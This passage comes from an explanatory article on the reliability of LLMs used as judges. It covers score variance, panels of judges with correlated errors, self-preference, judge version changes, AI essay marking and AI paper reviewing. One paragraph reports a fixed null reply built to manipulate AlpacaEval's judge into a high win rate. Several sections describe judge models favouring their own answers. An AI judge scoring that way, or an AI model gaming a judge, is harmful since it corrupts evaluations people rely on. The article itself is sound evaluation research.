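Gemini's scores averaged 1.4 points more than GPT's for the same answers. The panel's top three models were only 0.14 points apart.

### The parts of a score

Zhu and colleagues take one answering model at a time and write each score as a sum:

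score = mean + scenario + generation + judge + residual

The mean is the average score that the panel would give the model in the long run. The scenario term is how easy or hard a particular question is for that model, and the generation term is how good one answer is compared with the model's other answers to the same question. The judge term is how far a judge's scores for this model are above or below the panel's average, so the five judge terms add up to zero. The residual covers everything else, including occasion noise and a judge's reactions to particular questions.

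Suppose a benchmark has n questions and m answers to each, and K judges from a panel of P score them all. The variance of the model's average score is then:

variance = scenario/n + generation/(nm) + residual/(nmK) + (judge/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

Each word on the right is the variance that term contributes to a single score. The last fraction is 1 when one judge does all the scoring and 0 when the whole panel scores, because the judge terms then cancel. The number of questions, n, appears in every term except the judge term.

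For Claude's answers on MT-Bench, the four variances were 0.393 for scenario, 0 for generation (too small to detect), 0.427 for judge and 0.830 for residual. With 80 questions, one answer to each and one judge:

0.393/80 + 0/80 + 0.830/80 + 0.427 = 0.005 + 0 + 0.010 + 0.427 = 0.442

The judge term makes up 96.5% of the total variance, and 94.7% to 97.0% for the other four models. The standard deviation is √0.442, or 0.67 points. Doubling the number of questions would lower it to 0.66, and an infinite number would lower it to 0.65.

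These figures apply to someone who reads Claude's score on its own. In a ranking, one judge usually scores all the models, so any leniency that applies equally to all of them cancels out. Bias that differs between models remains and can still decide the order. The four other judges scored Gemini's answers 0.11 to 0.19 points higher than GPT's, while GPT scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini's.

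The judge term, like a university marker's leniency, counts as bias or noise depending on how people use the judge. Gemini gave Claude's answers 9.62, one point above the panel's average. That point is bias for a company that uses only Gemini, but noise for someone who picks one of the five judges at random. Most of that noise is level noise, because Gemini scored nearly every model generously.

### Rotating the judges

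*CyclicJudge* shuffles the questions and then assigns the judges to them in turn. Shuffling prevents a pattern in the question order from giving one judge all the mathematics. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge scores 16. This takes 80 requests, the same as using one judge throughout, but the judge terms cancel. The variance for Claude falls from 0.442 to 0.015. Most of this reduction comes from using several judges, since picking a judge at random for each question would lower the variance to 0.021.

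Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each method gave a different top-ranked model from the full panel's ranking. With five requests per question on MT-Bench, the winner changed in 51% of trials with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% when all five judges scored the same answer and 20% with rotation. Rotation did better than having all five judges score one answer because it spread the five requests over five different answers. With fifty requests per question, the rate fell to 0.2% for rotation but stayed at about 50% for a single judge. On MindEval, a single judge changed the winner in 20% of trials because only Qwen disagreed with the panel's choice, and the methods with several judges never changed it.

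The MT-Bench rates are less serious than they look. Many of the changes swapped models that were practically equal, since the panel's top two were 0.03 points apart. The rates also measure agreement with the panel, which may be wrong.

Rotating judges works for averages over many items but not for decisions about single items. If a school assigned essays to five AI judges in turn, the class average would be sound, but each student's mark would depend on which judge they got. To avoid this, the school has to either have every judge score every essay or estimate each judge's leniency and subtract it. Such an estimate may not hold for another task. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, but on MindEval its average of 3.45 out of 5 was below the panel's 3.62.

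Subtracting leniency also leaves pattern noise, which can be large. In the German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE*, scores varied far more between judges than between reruns. The rank correlations between the three judges were only 0.43 to 0.68, depending on the criterion, so the judges differed in more than leniency. For faithfulness to the source, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score on 90% of the outputs. It marked answers down for causal links that the source did not state outright, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer. Because the two models applied different standards, a clearer rubric might help more here than a larger panel.

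### Errors that the judges share

Averaging over a panel removes only the errors on which its members differ. If all five judges overrate long answers, the panel's mean includes that error, and rotation leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors cost. Suppose k judges have errors of equal variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Independent judges would achieve v/k, so the panel is worth only this many independent judges:

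effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel can be equivalent to more than two independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation on four tasks for nine models from seven developers, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible explanation of a short story. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tasks, and the majority label was the reference. In RewardBench, the models picked the better of two chatbot answers.

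| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel, but identifying it requires reference judgements. Without them, a panel still protects against choosing a bad judge.

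Some correlation between judges' errors is unavoidable because hard items are hard for everyone. To test how much this explains, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among MNLI items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the original correlation. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that the human majority rejected. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

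Choosing models from different developers helped less than one might expect. The correlations on MNLI ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taking the best judge from each of the seven developers gave an effective number of 1.9. Yang, Hou and Yang likewise found that juries of different models were less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. Kohli also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

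Different models are still better than repeats. Yang, Hou and Yang measured a correlation of about 0.95 between repeated votes of one Qwen3 judge, and at that level nine votes count as only 1.05 independent votes. Nine different models count as about two. Because their votes are still correlated, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those 319, or 9%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

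Some methods use the panel's consensus to correct individual judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. This reduced the spread between judges by up to 63%, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 prompts. This rise suggests that many of the differences between the judges were errors. But Zhang and colleagues concede that if most judges favour long answers, their method could strengthen that bias, and the smaller spread would make it harder to notice.

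*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a panel of AI judges cannot always determine the true ranking of several models without human labels. Pass/fail verdicts are enough if a judge makes errors at the same rates for every model and passes good answers more often than bad ones, because a higher pass rate then means more good answers. With three or more possible marks, the scores are no longer guaranteed to determine the ranking, however many judges and items there are.

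For example, suppose a judge gives model A a 1 on 40% of its answers and a 3 on the rest, and gives model B a 2 every time. If the judge is always right, A is better, with an average of 2.2 to B's 2.0. Now suppose the judge gives a 3 to 40% of the answers that deserve a 1, and is otherwise right. It then gives a 1 to only 60% of the answers that deserve one, so the true share of these among A's answers is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. A's true average is 1.67, and B is better. The scores are the same in both cases, and adding judges with the same flaw would not distinguish them. Only outside information can, such as the human labels used in the section on correcting a pass rate.

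### Self-preference

On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 was the only judge to put GPT-5.2's answers first. Gemini also put its own answers first, but the panel put Gemini's answers first too. A judge that picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better, and its win rate is not enough to tell which. The usual solution is to compare the judge's scores with someone else's assessment of the same answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this by subtracting a trusted reference score from the score the judge gives its own answer.

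Measuring self-preference also requires subtracting the judge's general leniency. On MindEval, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, Claude scored its own sessions 0.41 points above the panel's average for those sessions. It scored the other four models' sessions 0.54 to 0.74 points below the panel's average. Relative to its usual strictness, Claude therefore favoured its own work by about one point.

Ranks avoid the problem of leniency, because a judge cannot rank everything highly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Their measure of self-preference is the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer minus the rank that its own model gave it. If the others place an answer fifth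 on average and its own model places it third, the result is +2. The average was +1.22 places, and it was positive for all eight models. Four of them show how differently the measures can behave:

| Judge | Own answer beats a competitor | Own rank advantage (places) | Own score minus others' score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
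| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It may have scored all answers strictly, and the other models' answers even more strictly than its own. Qwen3.8-27B rarely put its own answers ahead, but still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

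The rank measure limits how much bias Claude Opus 5 could show. The other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so its advantage could be no more than about 1.0, even if it always ranked itself first. Its advantage was 0.97, and its win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at 1.04 on average. Its place in the middle of the eight judges is therefore weak evidence of how biased it would be towards its own answers if they were weaker.

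Hiding the models' names does not eliminate self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. When they removed the scoring criteria, it remained, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The judges are probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it cites. They may not be wrong to do so, since a model could apply the same defensible medical standard when it writes and when it judges. The question is still open because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

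Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant instead. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then had each of the 20 models compare its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders, and measured how often it chose its own both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when comparing equal answers from two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for others' answers, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229.

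Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Seven failed a basic test because they picked the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Of the 13 that passed, six still clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three did neither.

Many of the pairs that the method treats as equal probably were not, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline also does less to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, than Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. The designated answer is chosen arbitrarily from the two, so the baseline mainly reflects how often the judge picks the same answer when the order changes. A judge that likes long answers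 and also writes them would still appear to prefer its own.

This may partly explain why studies disagree about the direction. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in every model, including two from Anthropic, while *MÖVE* found no significant self-preference in three older judges, though it had only 40 outputs from each judge's own model. The studies used different tasks, models and standards of quality, so a result for one judge on one task doesn't reliably carry over to another judge or task.

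Yang, Hu and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the judge pick the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then taking the majority verdict. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but the fall was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much smaller for the others. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help.

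A simpler remedy is to stop models from judging their own answers, but this can introduce a new bias. If we delete each model's scores for itself from the MT-Bench table and average the rest, Gemini drops from first place to third, with 8.47 against 8.73 for GPT and 8.64 for Claude. It drops because Gemini is the panel's most lenient judge, and its scores now count for every model except itself. A fair comparison of any two models excludes both as judges. On that basis Gemini leads GPT by 0.16 points and Claude by 0.09. Where related models might favour each other, we can also exclude judges from the same family as either model.

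### When a newer version replaces the judge

Developers regularly withdraw old models, so an institution may have to change judges even if it was happy with the one it had. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied the effect on scores. They gave the same machine learning research proposals to the old and new versions of three open models and expressed changes in the average score in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

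| Replacement | Change in average score | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the last column would have happened anyway, because rerunning the same version also changes which proposals rank highest. The new version increased turnover by a further 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

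The average score is a poor guide to what went wrong. Gemma's average hardly changed, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. This may well be an improvement, but it means no single correction can convert old scores into new ones. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so someone who read only its comments would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version still separated good work from bad on a set of code reviews.

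Zhang and Yang propose a check, taking about 200 requests, before an institution switches to a new version of its judge. The old and new versions each score a few dozen items of known quality from the same field at least twice. If the new version gives over half of the items the same score, or barely separates good items from flawed ones, the institution should not use it. If the two versions agree with each other on the order of the items less than each agrees with itself on a rerun, old and new scores are not comparable, and the institution should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If the new scores are only higher or lower overall, it can adjust the scores.

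They chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data, but applied them unchanged to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check showed that the new version was stricter and that an adjustment was needed. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions put 33% on different sides of the pass mark before the adjustment and 19% after it. An applicant near the pass mark could therefore still get a different result because the version changed.

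A larger or newer judge is not necessarily more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang made 18 comparisons, each testing on one dataset whether moving to the next larger Qwen3 model or the next MiniMax release improved accuracy. Only two showed a statistically reliable gain, both for the move from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

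## Marking student essays

The Times Higher Education headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) comes from a study of 50 essays. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a UK university. One academic had already marked each essay on seven criteria, which combine into an overall mark out of 100. In the simplest of four set-ups, the models received the rubric and an essay. In another, they marked the essays one after another in a single chat. In the other two, they also received human marks, either alone or with the marker's feedback.

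The human marks averaged 66.1. The AI averages ranged from 3.6 marks below that to 7.3 above, and six of the eight combinations of model and set-up were significantly higher. Both extremes came from GPT-5.1 Instant, whose average was lowest when it had only the rubric and an essay, and highest when it marked the essays in one chat. Changing the set-up therefore moved its average by more than the ten marks that separate most British degree classes. GPT-4o with only the rubric and an essay averaged 1.2 marks higher than the academics, which could be chance. The six significantly higher averages all came from set-ups that gave the models more than the rubric and an essay.

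The AI's marks for individual essays agreed less with the academic's than the averages suggest. Overall marks differed by −24 to +21. (The 40-mark gap in the article was for a single criterion, organisation.) Kay and colleagues report a slope of 0.038, meaning that when the human mark rose by 1, the AI mark rose by an average of 0.038. Two essays 30 marks apart by the academic's standard would therefore get AI marks about 1 apart. Errors in the human marks explain part of this low slope, because an ideal judge would not repeat them. But even if half the variance in the human marks were error, an ideal judge would have a slope of 0.5.

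### Studies in which AI marked lower

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) uses 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. The researchers chose prompts for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 of them and tested the models on the other 608. All three models gave lower marks than the human markers at all three universities, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks on average.

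Corsi and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, the usual statistic in essay marking:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between AI and human marks) / (average squared difference if the same marks were paired at random)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and unlike a correlation it falls when a judge is too lenient or too harsh. The best single model scored 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.41 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models chose the same degree class as the human marker for only about a third of the assignments. The highest rank correlations at the three universities were 0.67, 0.46 and 0.43, respectively. Correlations between two human markers in compulsory psychology courses have ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, so the Cambridge correlation is within the human range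 and the other two are just below it.

Averaging the three models did not reliably improve on the best one. With the human mark held fixed, the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.78. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human marks. If the human marked an essay too low and all three models marked it correctly, the models would appear to share an error.

Other studies also differ on whether models mark too harshly or too leniently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 were harsher than the human reference. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 18 open models on essays by US students in grades 6 to 10, and 12 were harsher. In Estonia, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026)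 found a GPT judge too lenient, even in a version meant to be harsh.

| Study | Essays compared | AI judges | Average AI mark minus human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 50 | 2 models, 4 set-ups | −3.6 to +7.3 out of 100 |
| Corsi and colleagues | 608 | 3 | −4.2 to −0.8 out of 100 |
| Sunkavalli | 977 | 12 | −189 to +30 out of 1,000 |
| Rangel and Davalos | 1,000 | 18 | −0.49 to +0.28 on a scale from 1 to 6 |
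| *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* | 764 | 1 | +4.3 out of 27 |

Leniency therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the human standard, so a school cannot find the right correction in someone else's study. Score compression is much more consistent across these studies, and the section on reviewing research papers covers it.

### Comparative judgement

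Some schools avoid the problem of leniency by comparing essays instead of marking them. No More Marking, a British company, sells a service that uses comparative judgement, in which a judge sees two pieces of writing and picks the better one. Software then fits the decisions from many pairs to one scale. The standard model gives each piece a value and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

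where a and b are the values of the two pieces. The software looks for the values that make the actual decisions most probable. If A, B and C have values of 1, 0 and −1, A should beat B in 73% of judgements and C in 88%. The software can place A and C on the scale through their comparisons with B, even if no judge ever sees them together. Position bias can still distort the decisions, and the scale has no pass mark until someone adds pieces whose grades are already known.

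*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, April 2026) reviews the company's first year with AI judges. Christodoulou and Wheadon are its director of education and chief executive, and their article promotes the service. They report that in creative writing, two human judges agree on about 85% of pairs, and an AI judge agrees with a human on 82–83%. When they split schools between AI and human judges, the correlations between pupils' results in successive sessions were similar for both groups. The AI results also showed children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research had found.

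Christodoulou and Wheadon conclude that the AI judges reward the same qualities as teachers. After every assessment, Christodoulou reads the best pieces, the weakest pieces and those with the largest disagreements. Most of the large disagreements happened because people had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting, and she could find no way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI. However, only one expert reader searched, and the company had not yet run systematic adversarial tests. Agreement between teachers and AI judges also can't rule out a bias they share, such as a preference for long essays.

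People still make 10% of the decisions, so that a human sees every piece twice. This is a good check on the whole system. With 1,000 human decisions, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a fall from 83% to 78% would stand out. But two human decisions per piece are too few to reveal a mistake in marking one child's work.

### Testing for length bias

A correlation between length and marks does not show bias, because longer essays are often better, with room for more argument and evidence. In the US essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, the rank correlation with length was 0.73 for human scores and 0.42 for the median AI judge. Rangel and Davalos also used 100 human-scored essays to convert length into scores, which had a kappa of 0.69 with human scores on the remaining essays. None of the 18 uncorrected AI judges had a kappa above 0.60.

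Padding an essay without adding content, for example by restating a paragraph, can show whether length alone raises the mark. This test needs no human marks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. These models are old, but the method is still useful. Padding usually makes an essay worse, so a mark that stays the same may already be too generous. A model might detect crude repetition but reward a fluent, empty paragraph, so it is sensible to try several kinds of padding.

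The other test uses essays as students wrote them, and fits this equation by regression:

AI mark = a + b × human mark + c × length

Here c measures how much more the AI gives to longer essays with the same human mark. We can estimate the corresponding partial correlation from Rangel and Davalos's figures. Their median AI judge had a correlation of 0.53 with human scores, so the correlation between AI score and length, with the human score held fixed, is roughly

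(0.42 − 0.53 × 0.73) / √((1 − 0.53²) × (1 − 0.73²)) = 0.06

This is close to zero, yet the median AI judge scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Both results can hold because human scores rise steeply with length and AI scores rise less steeply, so the AI's signed error falls as essays get longer. This can happen even if the judge does not penalize length. It may be missing qualities that usually come with length, or the human markers may be rewarding length itself.

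Errors in the human marks can also make an unbiased AI judge look biased in the regression. Suppose two essays have the same human mark but one is much longer. If longer essays are usually better, the human marker is more likely to have underrated the long one, and an accurate judge will give it a higher mark. For example, if quality accounts for 75% of the variance in human marks and has a correlation of 0.7 with length, a judge that measures quality exactly would appear to add 0.28 standard deviations to its mark for each standard deviation of length. If human markers over-reward length, the distortion goes the other way, and a fair judge appears to penalise long essays. The two distortions could cancel, so a result of 0.06 does not prove that the AI judges are neutral.

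The padding test avoids both distortions, so it is the better test of whether length itself raises a mark. The regression is still useful for finding who gains or loses in an actual class, because few students pad their essays the way a researcher would.

### Correcting for length

The regression approach became popular through AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model. Chatbots could raise their win rates by giving longer answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues released a length-controlled version. They fitted a model that predicts the judge's choice from the chatbot, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then recalculated each win rate with the length difference set to zero. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

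Chatbot Arena later applied a similar correction to its human votes, which also accounted for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. But a regression can only correct for the features included in it. Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues wrote a fixed reply that answered none of the questions but was designed to manipulate the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

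Rangel and Davalos used length in the opposite way, adding it to the AI scores to bring them closer to human scores. With 100 human-scored essays, combining length with the average score of the three best models gave a kappa of 0.76, slightly above the 0.745 reported for two human raters. In one of their fitted formulas, the length term was 1.39 times the natural logarithm of the word count. Doubling an essay's length would therefore add 1.39 × 0.69 = 0.96 points on a scale from 1 to 6, even if the AI scores stayed the same, so a student who knew this could raise their score by padding. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in this way for consequential decisions.

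These corrections have opposite aims. AlpacaEval's correction removes the advantage of length because its designers did not want to reward it, while Rangel and Davalos's correction restores the advantage that human markers gave it. An exam board would have to decide whether to reward length before choosing between them.

The direction of any length bias also varies with the task. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured how strongly essay length correlated with scores from Llama 3.1 70B and from human raters. Llama's correlation was lower than the human raters' on the same collection of US school essays (0.47 against 0.71) but higher on essays by English learners (0.33 against 0.18).

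### Surface polish

On the psychology assignments, AI marks also followed surface features that human marks mostly did not. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and word count. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them, while the average of the three AI marks correlated with 20. Averaging explains some of the difference, because it reduces noise and so strengthens correlations. The AI correlations were stronger than the human ones for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan, but for only 14 at Nottingham.

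OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on the same assignments, groups these features into broader categories. AI marks were higher for longer texts with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more explicit links between ideas. These associations were small for AI marks and negligible for human marks. They don't show that the features themselves raised the marks, since an essay with better sentences may also have better ideas. A counterfactual test would be to rewrite an essay's sentences, keep its argument and check whether the mark changes.

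The Estonian study included 20 exam essays written by GPT-4.1. The GPT judge gave full marks to 19 of them and took one point off the last for spelling. It gave the students' essays an average of 18.2 out of 27, while human markers gave them an average of 13.95. The judge may have rewarded polish or favoured text from a related model, or the GPT-4.1 essays may have been good. Human marks for the same 20 essays would help separate these explanations.

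### Second-language writers and other groups

A judge that is too strict about surface errors could disadvantage people writing in a second language. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored the English learners' essays 1.04 points too low for grammar and 1.05 points too low for spelling and punctuation conventions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for cohesion, how well the text holds together, were only 0.12 points too low. The prompt did not tell the model that the writers were learners, and human raters may have made allowances for learners.

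These figures don't establish discrimination, because the model might be just as strict about native speakers' grammar. To test this, an assessor would give both groups the same writing task and compare the model's errors on essays with equal human marks. Errors in the human marks can distort this comparison, as they do the length regression, so it works best with marks averaged over several human markers.

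Researchers have also changed the description of the student while keeping the essay the same. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* cites a study in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to students described as Black or White than to those described as Hispanic or with no race given. The Learning Agency calls the evidence inconclusive because few studies exist. *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females* (del Guidice, 2026) describes a Stanford study, *Marked Pedagogies*, that tested four AI models on 600 eighth-grade essays. The models gave some groups more praise and less criticism for identical essays. This result concerns written feedback, and marks might not change in the same way. Removing names and descriptions before marking prevents this bias, but a judge can still react to the writing itself.

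### Pre-marked scripts as a running check

Exam boards have long had to keep thousands of human markers to one standard. In England, senior examiners agree marks for a set of scripts before the main marking begins. Other examiners practise on some of these scripts, then have to mark more of them accurately enough before they can start. During on-screen marking, the board mixes more pre-marked scripts, often called seeds, into each examiner's queue without identifying them. If an examiner's marks differ too much from the agreed ones, a supervisor can stop the examiner from marking, discuss the errors and have the affected work marked again.

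The same check can detect changes in an AI judge. Sunkavalli simulated rescoring 20 essays each time a new model version replaced an old one, and testing whether the average score had changed. This detected four of five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth shifted the average by only 19 points out of 1,000, and detecting it took about 100 essays. The change in a single essay's score between versions had a standard deviation of at least 47 points, so the average change across 20 essays has a standard error of at least 47/√20, or about 10.5 points. A 19-point shift is less than twice that, which is too small to detect reliably.

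Measuring the bias requires human marks for some of the essays, and a smaller bias requires more of them. Distinguishing a bias from zero takes roughly (2 × standard deviation of the errors / bias)² essays. If the standard deviation is 0.85 points, a few essays are enough to detect a bias of 1 point, but a bias of 0.05 needs more than 1,000. Kucia and colleagues found the same pattern. Five essays were usually enough for the English learners' scores, while Llama 3.1 70B's bias of 0.05 on the US school essays, which is so small that it would rarely matter, took 515 essays to detect in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other.

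An AI that fails a check has to be corrected differently from a human examiner, who can learn from a conversation. Kay and colleagues found only modest and inconsistent gains from giving ChatGPT human marks and feedback. Corsi and colleagues told their models to avoid bunching marks in the middle, but this improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks worked better, reducing its average absolute error from 7.4 to 6.7.

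Correcting for a judge's leniency still leaves many wrong decisions. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the leniency of Amazon's Nova Lite, a very harsh judge, and corrected its other scores accordingly. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, the share of essays it wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of all essays were still wrongly passed or failed, at least when compared with human scores, which contain errors themselves.

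The scripts should also cover the range of marks. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models' marks were only 1.7 too low on assignments that human markers had given 60–64, but 11.9 too low on first-class work. A set of mostly average scripts would not have shown the larger error. Where possible, the scripts should come from the same assignment. Rangel and Davalos fitted their combination of AI scores and length on six essay topics and tested it on a seventh. It worked well on most topics, but on the one with the longest essays it did worse than the best uncorrected AI judge.

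A board can therefore use pre-marked scripts to tell when an AI judge has changed and roughly how far to adjust its marks, but passing the check doesn't make the judge reliable enough to mark alone. In England, *Principles of AI use in marking*, published by the exam regulator Ofqual, confirms that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaks the rules for the qualifications Ofqual regulates.

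## Reviewing research papers

Some machine learning conferences publish their reviewers' scores, which makes it easy to compare AI judges with people. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, review 1,441 papers submitted to two of these conferences (991 to ICLR 2023 and 450 to NeurIPS 2022). Three to five people had already reviewed each paper. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human scores averaged 5.70 and the AI scores 6.86, a bias of +1.16 points.

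Zhu and colleagues designed the prompt to prevent such generous scoring. They told the model to be critical and, for every possible score, gave it an example paper that had received exactly that score from all its human reviewers. The model was supposed to award a score only to papers at least as good as the example. On the ICLR papers, they also tried leaving out the examples, and telling the model to review like the most critical member of a top committee. ICLR allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and the model never gave a 1 or a 10. The last two columns are calculated from the shares.

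| Instructions | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 6 | Score 8 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With example papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Without example papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Most critical reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 | 1.0 |

With the harshest instructions, the mean score came close to the human average, but this was because almost three-quarters of the papers received the same score.

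### A slope below one

GPT-5-mini overrated weak papers the most. ICLR papers with a human average of about 3.5 got AI scores 2.48 points higher on average, while papers with a human average of about 7.5 got AI scores 0.34 points lower. The average AI score therefore rose from 5.98 to 7.16 while the human score rose by 4 points, a slope of 1.18/4 = 0.295. The line through these two points is

AI score = 4.95 + 0.295 × human score

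A regression of the AI judge's scores on human scores would fit one line to all the papers. A slope of 1 would mean that the AI judge separates good papers from bad ones by as many points as people do. Score compression lowers the slope below 1.

Subtracting a constant cannot correct this, because the error (4.95 − 0.705 × human score) changes with the human score. If we subtract the average bias of 1.16 points from every score, papers with a human average of 3.5 are still scored 1.32 points too high, and papers with a human average of 7.5 are scored 1.50 points too low instead of 0.34. A constant lowers the whole line without making it steeper. The section on screening grant applications covers corrections that change the slope.

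A low slope doesn't always mean a narrow range, because it also depends on how well the judge orders the papers:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of AI scores / standard deviation of human scores)

If a judge's scores are spread as widely as people's but have a correlation of only 0.3 with them, the regression slope is also 0.3. GPT-5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 1.4. If the human averages had a similar spread, its main problem was that it ranked the papers differently from people, which stretching the scale would not fix.

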